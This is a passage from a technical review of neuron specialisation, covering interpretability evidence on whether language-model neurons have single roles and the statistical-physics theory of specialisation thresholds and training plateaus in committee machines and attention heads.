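This is good evidence of alignment in a real layer, but not of monosemanticity, since a faithful copy of a neuron that responds to five unrelated things will respond to all five. It also doesn't mean that retraining a whole model would produce the same neurons. In GPT-2 small, only 4.16% of neurons had a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds. That comparison used activations instead of weights, and the retrained models learned their own lower layers, whereas the copy of the Gemma layer was trained on the original layer's inputs and outputs.

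Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern with transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate an MLP layer using a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons matched at least one feature of a transcoder with about 32,000 features, and 93% did with about 256,000. The features that matched neurons were also the ones that recurred when the researchers retrained a transcoder from another seed. Few transcoder features matched neurons in early layers, and such matches became common only about halfway through the model.

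### Does a trained neuron have one job?

For several years, the standard view was that neurons do not generally specialise in one feature. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Its best-known example was a neuron in an image model, InceptionV1, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neuron when they rarely occur together. Researchers use transcoders and similar tools largely to separate these features. Some current work still starts from this view. For example, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several AI agents to explain neurons with multiple meanings.

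*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped create the older view. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and each sign is called a pole. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

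Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and extends it to related ones. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. On this account, the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

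An inventive enough person may be able to find one description for almost any mixture of meanings. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on judgement. It changes with how closely related two jobs must be to count as one, and with how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron, for example, fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for sea voyages in general and for steam engines. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi also warns against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

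Testing the descriptions is one way to make the claim less dependent on taste. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, which is a fairly easy test. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from the description, and this recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Most of the neurons had either one mode (a group of related uses) or one mode that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

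These results depend heavily on activation strength. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run of the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge could sort texts by the neuron they activate. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features at the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the neurons' whole range. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, changed how a model handled one concept by intervening only within a certain range of a neuron's activation, which damaged other concepts much less than masking the whole neuron did. So one researcher can call a neuron monosemantic while another calls it polysemantic, and both can be right about the activations they examined.

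The answer also depends on whether "job" means what activates a neuron or what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The neuron isn't monosemantic by the definition above because its inputs are unrelated, but a person can explain its output in one word.

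Neurons with clear roles would be of limited use if every task needed hundreds of thousands of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement, such as following "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones and fixed the others at their mean activations. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating only those 200 removed almost all of it. Circuits of learned features were no smaller. But these neurons may also matter for many other tasks, so the small size of the circuit doesn't show that they are specialised.

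There also seems to be a limit to how narrowly neurons specialise. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best transcoder feature activated more strongly on the phrase itself than on anything else in a large sample of web text. For neurons the figure was close to zero, even though they scored 0.988 out of 1 on the same task in a standard probing test. A neuron's activation can help to identify a phrase without the neuron being dedicated to it. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it is a mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron activated most strongly on the phrase itself for 20.1% of phrases.

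## Phase transitions in physics and the exact model of specialisation

To predict when a committee machine will specialise, physicists use the same kind of calculation they use for a magnet. The magnet comes first because it is easier to follow.

### A magnet

Iron can stay magnetised below about 770 °C but not above it. Each atom acts as a small magnet, and neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way. Heat disrupts this alignment, and above 770 °C the atoms no longer stay aligned over long distances.

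The magnetisation, m, is the average direction of the atoms. It is 1 if they all point up, −1 if they all point down and 0 if the directions cancel out. It is the order parameter, because it is zero in the hot phase and non-zero in the cold one. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies to move between phases.

To predict m, physicists calculate a quantity called the free energy. At temperature T, an arrangement of atoms with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), if T is measured in units of energy. Aligned arrangements have low energy, so each of them is relatively likely. But there are very few of them. Only one arrangement has every atom pointing up, while an enormous number have half the atoms up and half down. The entropy, S, is the logarithm of the number of arrangements with a given m. Multiplying that number by the probability of each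 arrangement gives exp(S − E/T), so the most likely m is the one with the lowest free energy:

F = E − TS

In the simplest model of a magnet, the Curie–Weiss model, each atom points up or down and interacts equally with all the others. For small m, the free energy per atom is

f(m) = constant + ½(T − J)m² + (T/12)m⁴

where J is the strength of the interaction. The J term is the energy that the atoms save by lining up, and the T terms are the price they pay in entropy. If T is greater than J, f is lowest at m = 0 and the iron has no magnetisation. If T is less than J, the m² term is negative, so f falls as m moves away from zero until the m⁴ term pushes it back up. The lowest point is at m = √(3(J − T)/T).

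This gives an m of 0.17 when T is 1% below J, and 0.35 when T is 4% below. Quadrupling the distance from the threshold only doubles the magnetisation, so it rises most steeply at first. The transition is continuous because the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump.

Turning every atom upside down doesn't change the energy, so f contains only even powers of m. Below the threshold, f therefore has two equally deep minima, at +m and −m, and the magnet settles into one of them. A weak stray field or chance determines which. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking because the magnet's state lacks the up-down symmetry of the laws that govern it.

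### Transitions with a jump

A different free energy can produce a first-order transition. Take

f(m) = am² − m⁴ + m⁶

and lower a gradually from 1. At first the only minimum is at m = 0. When a reaches 1/3, a second minimum appears at m = 0.58, but f is still lower at zero. At a = 1/4 the two are equally deep, and just below that value the lowest point is suddenly at m = 0.71. The order parameter has jumped.

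The old minimum remains a minimum past that point, until a reaches 0. A system that starts in it can stay there, because it would have to pass through less likely states to reach the better minimum. A system held this way is called metastable. Very pure water can remain liquid well below 0 °C for the same reason. Continuous transitions have no such metastable state, because the old minimum stops being a minimum at the point where the new ones appear.

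### Why the system has to be infinite

A magnet with a finite number of atoms has a finite number of arrangements. The probability of each arrangement changes smoothly with temperature, so every average over the arrangements does too. A curve of magnetisation against temperature therefore can't have a true corner or jump. Given enough time, a small magnet will flip between up and down, so its average magnetisation over time is zero at every temperature.

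The curve sharpens with size because the exponent in the probability of each value of m contains the free energy per atom multiplied by the number of atoms. Suppose one value of m has a free energy 0.01T per atom lower than another. With 100 atoms, the first value is e¹, or 2.7, times as likely. With 10,000 atoms it is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, which is more than 10⁴³. The corner becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many atoms, but a piece of iron has so many that the difference is too small to measure.

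In physics, a crossover is a rapid change that stays smooth however large the system is. The curves of a crossover and a phase transition can look the same at a single system size, so the way to tell them apart is to check whether the curve sharpens as the system grows.

### The committee machine as a magnet

The student studied by Afanah and Rosenow has K hidden neurons with N input weights each, and its output is

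(1/√K) × [ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(w_K·x)]

Every weight vector w has length one. The teacher has the same form, with weight vectors perpendicular to each other.

Two overlaps describe the state of the student. R is the overlap of a student neuron with its own teacher neuron, and S is its overlap with each of the other teacher neurons. The order parameter is

Δ = R − S

Each student neuron resembles all the teacher neurons equally when Δ is 0, and the student is a copy of the teacher when Δ is 1. Because of permutation symmetry, it is arbitrary which student neuron pairs up with which teacher neuron, so the convention is to number the student neurons afterwards, giving partners the same number.

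The control parameter is α, the number of training examples divided by the number of weights, NK. A student with 1,000 inputs and 10 neurons has 10,000 weights, so an α of 2 means 20,000 examples.

A student's energy is its training error, which is half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, summed over all the examples. A student with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β is one divided by the "training temperature", a parameter that sets how much randomness there is in training. At zero temperature (infinite β), only the students with the lowest training error are possible, and at a very high temperature the examples barely affect the probabilities.

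Entropy works against specialisation, as it works against alignment in the magnet. Of all the directions a weight vector with 1,000 entries could have, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ has an overlap of at least 0.5 with a given teacher neuron. Specialised students fit the examples better, but there are far fewer of them, and when there are few examples this difference in number outweighs the better fit.

The student's free energy, unlike the magnet's, depends on which random examples the student received, so it has to be averaged over all possible training sets. This average is hard to calculate because the free energy involves a logarithm. The replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, gets around this by imagining n copies of the student trained on the same examples, solving the problem for whole numbers n, and then setting n to zero. That last step isn't rigorous, but Aubin,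 Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, proved that the method gives the right formula for a broad class of two-layer networks, subject to one technical assumption that they didn't prove.

### The threshold for ReLU neurons

Near the transition, Afanah and Rosenow's free energy simplifies to

f(Δ) = constant + (1 − α/α_c)Δ² + cΔ⁴

where c is positive. This has the same shape as the magnet's free energy. The 1 in the brackets is the entropy cost of specialising, and α/α_c is the gain from fitting the examples better, which grows in proportion to the number of examples. The two balance when α equals

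α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

At β = 5, this threshold is 1.83 examples per weight. At zero temperature it falls to 0.57, so specialisation can begin when there are fewer examples than weights. For the student with 10,000 weights, the two thresholds are about 18,300 and 5,700 examples. The formula is exact only in the limit where N and K go to infinity and K/N goes to zero.

Below α_c, the lowest point of f is at Δ = 0. Above it, setting the slope of f to zero gives a Δ that grows as the square root of α − α_c. At β = 5, c is about 0.64 at the threshold and

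Δ ≈ 0.65 √(α − 1.83)

The square-root law gives a Δ of about 0.065 when α is 0.01 above the threshold, and 0.13 when α is 0.04 above it. Numerical solutions of the full equations nearly match these values close to the transition but differ further away. The factor in front of the square root depends on β and shrinks towards zero as β goes to infinity, so the law holds only at temperatures above zero.

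The student's error on new inputs is 0.091 everywhere below the threshold, however many examples it has seen. Always guessing the teacher's average output would give an error of 0.170, so the unspecialised student has learned something. What it has learned follows from splitting ReLU into two parts:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

When the network adds up its neurons, the z/2 parts combine into a linear function of the input that depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. The unspecialised student gets this sum right, but many different sets of neurons have the same sum. The |z|/2 parts depend on the individual neurons and don't match the teacher's at all, which produces the error of 0.091.

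The same number appears in the threshold formula, which can also be written as α_c = 2π × (1/β + 0.091). The formula adds the training temperature to the student's remaining error, and both act as noise that the signal from individual teacher neurons has to overcome.

Just above the threshold, the error falls by only Δ²/4π, from 0.0908 to about 0.0895 at Δ = 0.13. A plot of error against α changes slope abruptly at the transition but does not jump. With far more data, the error falls as 1/(2αβ), which gives 0.005 at β = 5 and 20 examples per weight.

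The result assumes a particular form for the solution, including that all student neurons behave alike apart from their pairing, and Afanah and Rosenow didn't check whether the solution is stable when those assumptions are violated. In a closely related calculation, *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) lets the lengths of the weight vectors vary, with a penalty on large weights, instead of fixing them at one. Its results agree with the older, simpler calculations when the dataset is very large, but it reports that the behaviour of ReLU networks can change from continuous to discontinuous with smaller datasets. The finding that ReLU networks specialise continuously therefore applies to one particular set-up.

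### Sigmoidal neurons jump

If the same network has S-shaped neurons in place of ReLU, the transition is first-order. This result is much older. In 1998, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, carried out the replica calculation for a large number of sigmoidal neurons. Expanding their free energy for small Δ gives

f(Δ) = constant + Δ² − bαΔ³ + …

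with b positive. The entropy cost is Δ², as before, but the gain from fitting the examples now starts at Δ³. For a small enough Δ, the square is always bigger than the cube, however much data there is. The unspecialised state therefore never stops being a local minimum, and a student can specialise only by jumping past the barrier to a large Δ.

The Δ² term is missing because a sigmoidal function is odd, meaning that flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output. It therefore has no counterpart to the |z|/2 part of ReLU. Once the student has learned the linear part, the next part to learn is cubic, which gives very little information about the individual teacher neurons when the overlaps are small.

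Sigmoidal students also gain less from specialising. A sigmoidal function is close to a straight line over much of its range, and an unspecialised sigmoidal student already has an error of only 0.015, compared with 0.167 for guessing the average. It therefore needs much more data to make specialising worthwhile. At very high temperatures, specialisation depends on β times the number of examples per weight. ReLU students specialise when this reaches 6.3. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, a study by Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr from the same year, reports a threshold of 69.1 for sigmoidal students, at which Δ jumps from 0 to about three quarters.

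Biehl and colleagues also calculated that the transition is continuous with two sigmoidal neurons and first-order with three or more. This difference comes from symmetry. Swapping a student's two neurons turns Δ into −Δ without changing the network, so the free energy can contain only even powers of Δ, as in the magnet. With three neurons, a negative Δ means that each student neuron resembles the two other teacher neurons more than its own. No reordering turns this into a positive Δ, so the free energy can contain a Δ³ term, which makes Δ jump at the transition.

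Their network with five neurons has a first-order transition. In the same high-temperature units, a specialised state first appears as a local minimum at 44.3, becomes the better state at 46.6, and is the only one left after 62.8. In large networks, the unspecialised state persists up to about 4πK, so the range of data amounts over which a student can get stuck grows with the number of neurons.

### Sign neurons and linear neurons

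Aubin and colleagues studied a network of neurons that output only 1 or −1, where the network's output is their majority vote. The examples are free of noise, and the student network is given everything about the teacher except its weights. With two neurons, specialisation begins continuously at 2.04 examples per input, or 1.02 per weight. In a large network the transition is first-order. A specialised state appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes better than the unspecialised state at 7.65, where the error drops suddenly from about 0.28.

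| Hidden neurons | Transition | Threshold at high temperature (β × examples per weight) | Threshold at zero temperature (examples per weight) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, ReLU | Continuous | 6.3 | 0.57 | Afanah and Rosenow |
| Two, sigmoidal | Continuous | 23.7 | – | Biehl and colleagues |
| Many, sigmoidal | First-order | 69.1 | 1 | Biehl and colleagues; Ahr and colleagues |
| Two, sign | Continuous | – | 1.02 | Aubin and colleagues |
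| Many, sign | First-order | – | 7.65 | Aubin and colleagues |

Aubin and colleagues prove that linear neurons never specialise, however many there are. A sum of linear neurons depends only on the sum of their weight vectors. Two students with the same sum therefore give the same output on every input, so no amount of data can reveal the teacher's individual neurons. Specialisation needs some non-linearity, and the kind of non-linearity affects both how much data specialisation takes and whether it begins with a jump.

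### Wide and deep networks

All these calculations assume that the network has far fewer neurons than inputs. Transformer MLP layers have more neurons than inputs, four times as many in GPT-2 small.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer whose width is proportional to the number of inputs. With little data, the student learns certain combinations of the teacher's weights without matching any individual neuron. This phase is also unspecialised, but the student learns more than it would in a narrow network, because it can learn quadratic combinations as well as the linear sum. With enough data, student neurons begin to line up with teacher neurons.

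Unlike in a committee machine, the output weights in these networks can also differ from neuron to neuron. A teacher neuron with a large output weight strongly affects the answers, so the student can pick it out from fewer examples. If the output weights take a few distinct values, each group of neurons has its own threshold and the groups specialise one after another, strongest first. If the output weights vary continuously, there is an infinite sequence of transitions. If they are all equal, nearly all the neurons specialise together in one transition.

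A sharp transition may be hard to see in a real model. Even if each neuron has a sharp threshold, the fraction of specialised neurons could rise smoothly with the amount of data because the thresholds differ between neurons. A smooth rise therefore neither rules out phase transitions nor provides evidence for them.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, covers networks with several hidden layers. When the output weights are all equal, each layer has one transition, and the layers closest to the input specialise first. Deeper layers need more data, so a deeper teacher is harder to learn. The group tested the theory in simulations with one and two hidden layers. With three or more layers, the theory covers only activation functions whose linear and quadratic parts have been removed, which excludes standard ones such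 as ReLU and GELU. It also covers only fully connected networks, without attention or a residual stream.

### Copy heads: a transition in attention

A similar theory exists for part of a transformer, though for an attention head rather than an MLP neuron. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (June 2026) studies how much data a single head needs to learn to copy. The head receives a sequence of random tokens and must output the previous token at each position. This copying is the first half of an induction head, a two-part mechanism that lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

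For each position in a sequence, an attention head scores every position it could read from. In standard attention, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. In linear attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, the head divides the scores by the length of the sequence, so the weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one.

The theory describes the head with two numbers, called order parameters. One measures uniform pooling, in which the head reads from all positions equally, and the other measures copying, in which it reads only from the previous position. The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences. As in the committee machine, the data compete with the prior, which is the assumption that small weights are more likely than large ones. The data favour copying because it gives the right answers, while the prior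 favours simpler patterns.

With softmax, the transition is first-order. The head pools uniformly by default, but at a P of about 300 a state with strong copying becomes better, and the loss drops suddenly. For large sequence length L, this threshold grows roughly as L(ln L)².

Linear attention also has a phase transition, but it comes before copying begins. When P is small, the head ignores the context. As P grows, the head begins to pool uniformly through a continuous transition, whose threshold the paper puts at about 23 sequences in its theoretical section and about 100 in its experimental section. The change from pooling to copying comes later, around P = 320, and is a smooth crossover, whereas under softmax attention the change to copying is a phase transition.

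Symmetry also explains part of the difference here. A linear head's output stays the same if all its attention weights and the next set of weights both flip sign. This is the up-down symmetry of the magnet, and it breaks when pooling begins. It can't break again, so copying can take over without a second transition. A softmax head never has this symmetry because its attention weights are always positive.

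The researchers compared the theory with heads trained with Adam and with heads trained by a noisy method that samples from the distribution the theory describes. The order parameters of both closely matched the predictions over a range of P. All the softmax runs reached the best solution, but for linear attention the researchers trained several models at each P and kept only those that reached it.

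The theory covers one head in one layer, with random tokens and correct answers supplied at every position. Learning to copy also differs from specialisation in a committee machine, because a single head changes its function rather than a group of interchangeable neurons taking on different roles. The result is the closest thing to an exact phase transition in a transformer component, but it has little bearing on MLP neurons.

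### The amount of data is not training time

All these thresholds are for a student at equilibrium, meaning one that has trained on a fixed set of examples until its probability of being in any given state stops changing. Drawing a curve of Δ against α would require training a separate student to equilibrium for each value of α, so no single training run moves along that curve. The symmetry between neurons can also hold a student on a plateau during training, but that is a separate calculation.

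Ordinary training might not reach equilibrium. To investigate, Ahr and colleagues trained a student with 10 neurons and 150 inputs on 7,500 examples, or 5 per weight, at many learning rates. At small learning rates, the nearly constant errors at which training got stuck agreed well with those predicted for the specialised and unspecialised states. At larger learning rates, the errors could be much higher than predicted. Even where the agreement was good, they warned that the location of the transition shouldn't be expected to carry over to ordinary training, because the theory's temperature has no known equivalent in the learning rate.

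First-order transitions widen the gap because they create metastable states. Aubin and colleagues tested approximate message passing, widely believed to be the best efficient algorithm for this kind of problem. In a large network of sign neurons, it stays in the unspecialised state well beyond the number of examples at which the specialised state becomes better. With 100 neurons, about 765 examples per input would be enough in principle, but the algorithm would need on the order of 10,000. In the wide networks studied by Barbier and colleagues, Adam sometimes found the specialised state, but for some teachers the training time grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

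Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that plain gradient descent reached solutions that generalise as well as those of the noisy training in the theory. But they also found that the noisy training is exponentially slow for a range of data amounts, and they had to start the student close to the teacher to study the specialised state there.

These thresholds do not apply directly to language models that read their training text only once. The theory assumes that a model has trained on all the batches so far until nothing more changes, but at step 10,000 such a language model has taken only one step on each batch. Because the model sees more data with every step, a threshold in the amount of data can look like a threshold in training time. In a set-up like that of Aubin and colleagues, where the student makes the best possible use of its examples, no training method can reliably make the student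 specialise with less data than the threshold.

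## Why specialisation can look sudden during training

The thresholds for the committee machine apply to students that have trained to equilibrium on a fixed set of examples. But a single training run can also look as if it crosses a threshold. The loss barely changes for a long time and then drops steeply, and the neurons specialise during the drop, even though the learning rate and the source of the examples stay the same. In small networks, physicists can calculate that this happens because training amplifies small differences between neurons, slowly at first and then faster as the differences grow.

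### Neurons become alike before they differ

*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) gives an analytic solution for how a two-layer student network learns from a stream of examples labelled by a teacher network. The student's error falls quickly at first, then hardly changes for a long stretch, and only later falls towards zero. According to Zhou and colleagues, Saad and Solla traced the flat stretch, called the symmetric plateau, to a state in which every student neuron has the same overlap with every teacher neuron.

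The student's neurons start with different random weights, so they become alike only through training. As at equilibrium, the student first learns the linear part of the teacher's output, which depends only on the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. Training therefore pushes every student neuron in the same direction, towards the average of the teacher neurons. The neurons turn that way until the student has learned the linear part, and then the push disappears.

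*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021) gives formulas for the plateau when the neurons are S-shaped and the M teacher neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length one. The squared length of each student weight vector and the inner product of any two are both 1/(2M − 1), so the student vectors are identical. The cosine of the angle between them and each teacher vector is 1/√M. With two teacher neurons this is 0.71, so all the student vectors point halfway between the two teacher vectors.

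The error on the plateau is 0.0058 with two teacher neurons and rises to 0.0075 as the number of teacher neurons, M, grows. Both values are less than 5% of the error from always guessing the average output. When M is large, the student's weight vectors also become very short (7% of the teacher's length when M is 100), and the student is close to a linear network.

In this model the neurons differ at the start, and training makes them alike before making them different again. This reverses the order of events in Liu, Wang and Li's description.

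### The wait and the escape

Exactly identical neurons would never separate, but in practice small differences remain. Suppose one student neuron is slightly closer to teacher neuron 1 and another is slightly closer to teacher neuron 2. The first already reproduces slightly more of teacher neuron 1's contribution, so the remaining error pushes the second further towards teacher neuron 2. In the same way, the second's contribution causes the error to push the first further towards teacher neuron 1. The plateau is therefore an unstable fixed point, like a pencil balanced on its tip.

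Let δ be a student neuron's lead, meaning how much better it matches its own teacher neuron than the others. While δ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, so

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where δ₀ is the lead at the start of the plateau and λ is a growth rate that depends on the network and the learning rate. Growing from 0.01 to 1 takes ln(100)/λ, or 4.6/λ. Growing from 0.0001 to 1 takes 9.2/λ. In both cases the last tenfold increase, from 0.1 to 1, takes 2.3/λ. If λ is 0.001 per step, the waits are 4,600 and 9,200 steps, and the last tenfold increase takes 2,300 steps. These figures are approximate, because the exponential law breaks down as δ approaches 1.

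Most of this growth barely affects the loss. The loss is level at a fixed point, so a small lead changes it only in proportion to δ². When δ reaches 0.1, the loss has made about 1% of the drop it will make by the time δ reaches 1. A neuron that starts at 0.0001 takes 6.9/λ to reach 0.1, which is three quarters of the time it takes to reach 1. A plot of the loss therefore looks flat for most of this time and then drops sharply, while a plot of the logarithm of δ is a straight line throughout.

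*Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) reports the same exponential escape for inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. It also finds that, for a large teacher, the escape time grows as the square of the number of teacher neurons.

The plateau's length also depends on input size, but only weakly. Random starting weights give overlaps of about 1/√N for an input of size N, so the plateau lasts about ln(N)/(2λ), with time measured as the number of examples divided by N. That is about 3.5/λ for an input size of 1,000 and 6.9/λ for a million. Richert and colleagues found that the plateau's length depends on the logarithm of the spread in the initial overlaps.

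The same logarithm appears in convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position of the input. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) found that a student with the same kernel size as its teacher needs a number of examples proportional to D, the number of features at each position. A student with a larger kernel needs a number proportional to D log D. The extra factor comes from a saddle point that is symmetric under reflection of the kernel, and the student escapes it only by amplifying the random fluctuations in its initial weights.

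### Duplicated neurons and saddle points

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one dimension for each weight. A stationary point is a place where the ground is level. At a local minimum, no nearby point is lower. At a saddle point, the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, as it does at a mountain pass. The symmetric plateau surrounds a saddle point, and the loss falls from there if the student neurons move apart.

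*On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* (Inoue, Park and Okada) locates this saddle for a student and a teacher with two neurons each. It is the point that a student with a single neuron, counted twice, would reach at the end of training, so on the plateau the two-neuron student does as well as one neuron can.

A theorem by Fukumizu and Amari generalises this. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*. In a network at a stationary point, a neuron with input weights w and output weight a can be replaced by two neurons that both have input weights w, one with output weight γa and the other with (1 − γ)a. The wider network computes the same function and is also at a stationary point for every value of γ. These points form a line through the loss landscape.

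The gradient for each copy's output weight is still zero because it depends only on the copy's input weights and the network's errors, which haven't changed. The gradient for each copy's input weights is also zero because it is the old gradient, which was zero, multiplied by γ or 1 − γ.

Whether training can escape from such a point depends on what happens when the copies move apart. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, answer this for networks with smooth activation functions. Let the copies have shares s₁ and s₂ of the original output weight, with s₁ + s₂ = 1. If their input weights move by a₁ and a₂ in such a way that s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ = 0, the loss changes by approximately

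½ (s₁ a₁ᵀHa₁ + s₂ a₂ᵀHa₂)

The matrix H, which Ding and colleagues call the inner Hessian, combines the network's remaining errors with the curvature of the activation function at the original neuron.

With a single input, H is a number. If the shares are ½ and ½, moving the copies by ε and −ε changes the loss by ½Hε², so the loss falls when H is negative. If the shares are 2 and −1, moving the copies by ε and 2ε changes the loss by −Hε², so the loss falls when H is positive. With several inputs, H can be positive in some directions and negative in others, and then every point on the line is a saddle. Splitting a neuron in a network that is already at a saddle also produces only saddles.

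Widening a network therefore usually provides a way out of a point where a narrower network would be stuck, although stretches of the line can be stable. Martinelli and colleagues trained many networks with two inputs and one to five hidden neurons. Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended with duplicated neurons on a stable stretch. Adding biases eliminated almost all the stable stretches.

They found another kind of flat region, which they call a channel to infinity. In these channels, two neurons' input weights move closer together while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions, and the loss keeps falling extremely slowly. Ordinary training from random weights reached these channels with substantial probability. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a network is on a symmetric plateau and about to specialise.

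### What lengthens or removes the plateau

Extra student neurons can lengthen the plateau. When Richert and colleagues trained students with two or more neurons to match a teacher with two, the plateau's length grew in proportion to the number of student neurons, while its height stayed the same. The plateau grew longer because they divided the student's output by its number of neurons, which makes each neuron learn more slowly. When they raised the learning rate to compensate, the curves for different student sizes coincided.

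After the plateau, the student neurons specialised in groups. In a student with four neurons, two specialised in each teacher neuron. The error then fell in proportion to one over the square of the number of examples, so the drop ended in a long, gradual tail. When the student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the error falls exponentially.

Similar teacher neurons make the plateau longer because the saddle lies between them, so separating the student's neurons reduces the loss less. Inoue and colleagues found that the plateau's length scales roughly as the angle between the two teacher vectors to the power −3. Halving the angle therefore makes the plateau about eight times as long.

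Their remedy was natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how much it would change the network's output. Moving two nearly identical neurons apart hardly changes the output, so the method takes much larger steps in that direction. With a small enough learning rate, there was almost no plateau at any angle. The method is hard to use in large networks because it requires knowing the input distribution and inverting a large matrix.

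Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, instead derived the update rule that reduces the average error fastest at each step. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, this rule greatly shortened or removed the plateau. It seems to work by lengthening the weight vectors and pushing the student neurons in opposite directions, which amplifies the differences between them. The rule uses information that a real student wouldn't have, such as its own overlaps with the teacher.

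These results make it difficult to attribute the plateau to the task. Two runs with the same teacher and examples but different update rules can behave differently, with one showing a long plateau followed by a sudden drop and the other showing neither.

### Wide networks whose neurons never specialise

Some networks fit their data without specialisation. Zhou and colleagues describe the "lazy" regime of infinitely wide networks, in which the weights stay close to their initial values throughout training.

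This happens because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a network's output is the sum of k activations divided by √k. Changing every activation by 1/√k in the same direction changes the sum by √k, and therefore the output by 1. With a million neurons, each activation has to change by only a thousandth, so a neuron that starts with a best overlap of 0.1 still has an overlap of about 0.1 at the end of training. The network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity, and it cannot learn features.

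A very wide network isn't necessarily lazy, because neurons do learn features in the mean-field regime, which also describes infinitely wide networks. But the lazy regime shows that the loss can fall without any neuron specialising.

### Networks about as wide as their input

Saad and Solla's equations follow every overlap separately, which works for a few neurons. If a student and teacher each have 560 neurons, there are 313,600 overlaps between them. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a theory for networks this large that follows the distribution of the overlaps instead.

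The student and teacher both have d inputs and k neurons, and the ratio k/d stays fixed as the networks grow. As in the narrower committee machines, the inputs are random noise and the output weights are fixed at one. The student is trained on each example only once.

The theory starts by writing the activation function as a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which are uncorrelated for this kind of input. The student learns these parts at very different speeds:

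1. Linear. After a number of steps of order d/η, where η is the learning rate, the sum of the student's weight vectors matches the sum of the teacher's.
2. Quadratic. After about d²/η steps, the student also matches the quadratic part of the teacher's output. Tanh has no quadratic part, so tanh networks skip this stage.
3. Individual alignment. Much later, each student neuron begins to match a particular teacher neuron.

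The first two stages are collective. A two-neuron example shows why the quadratic part doesn't identify the teacher's neurons. If the teacher's weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its neurons' squared weighted sums add up to x₁² + x₂². A student with weight vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) gives ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², which is also x₁² + x₂². The sums of fourth powers differ, however. For the input (1, 0), the teacher's is 1 and the student's is 0.5.

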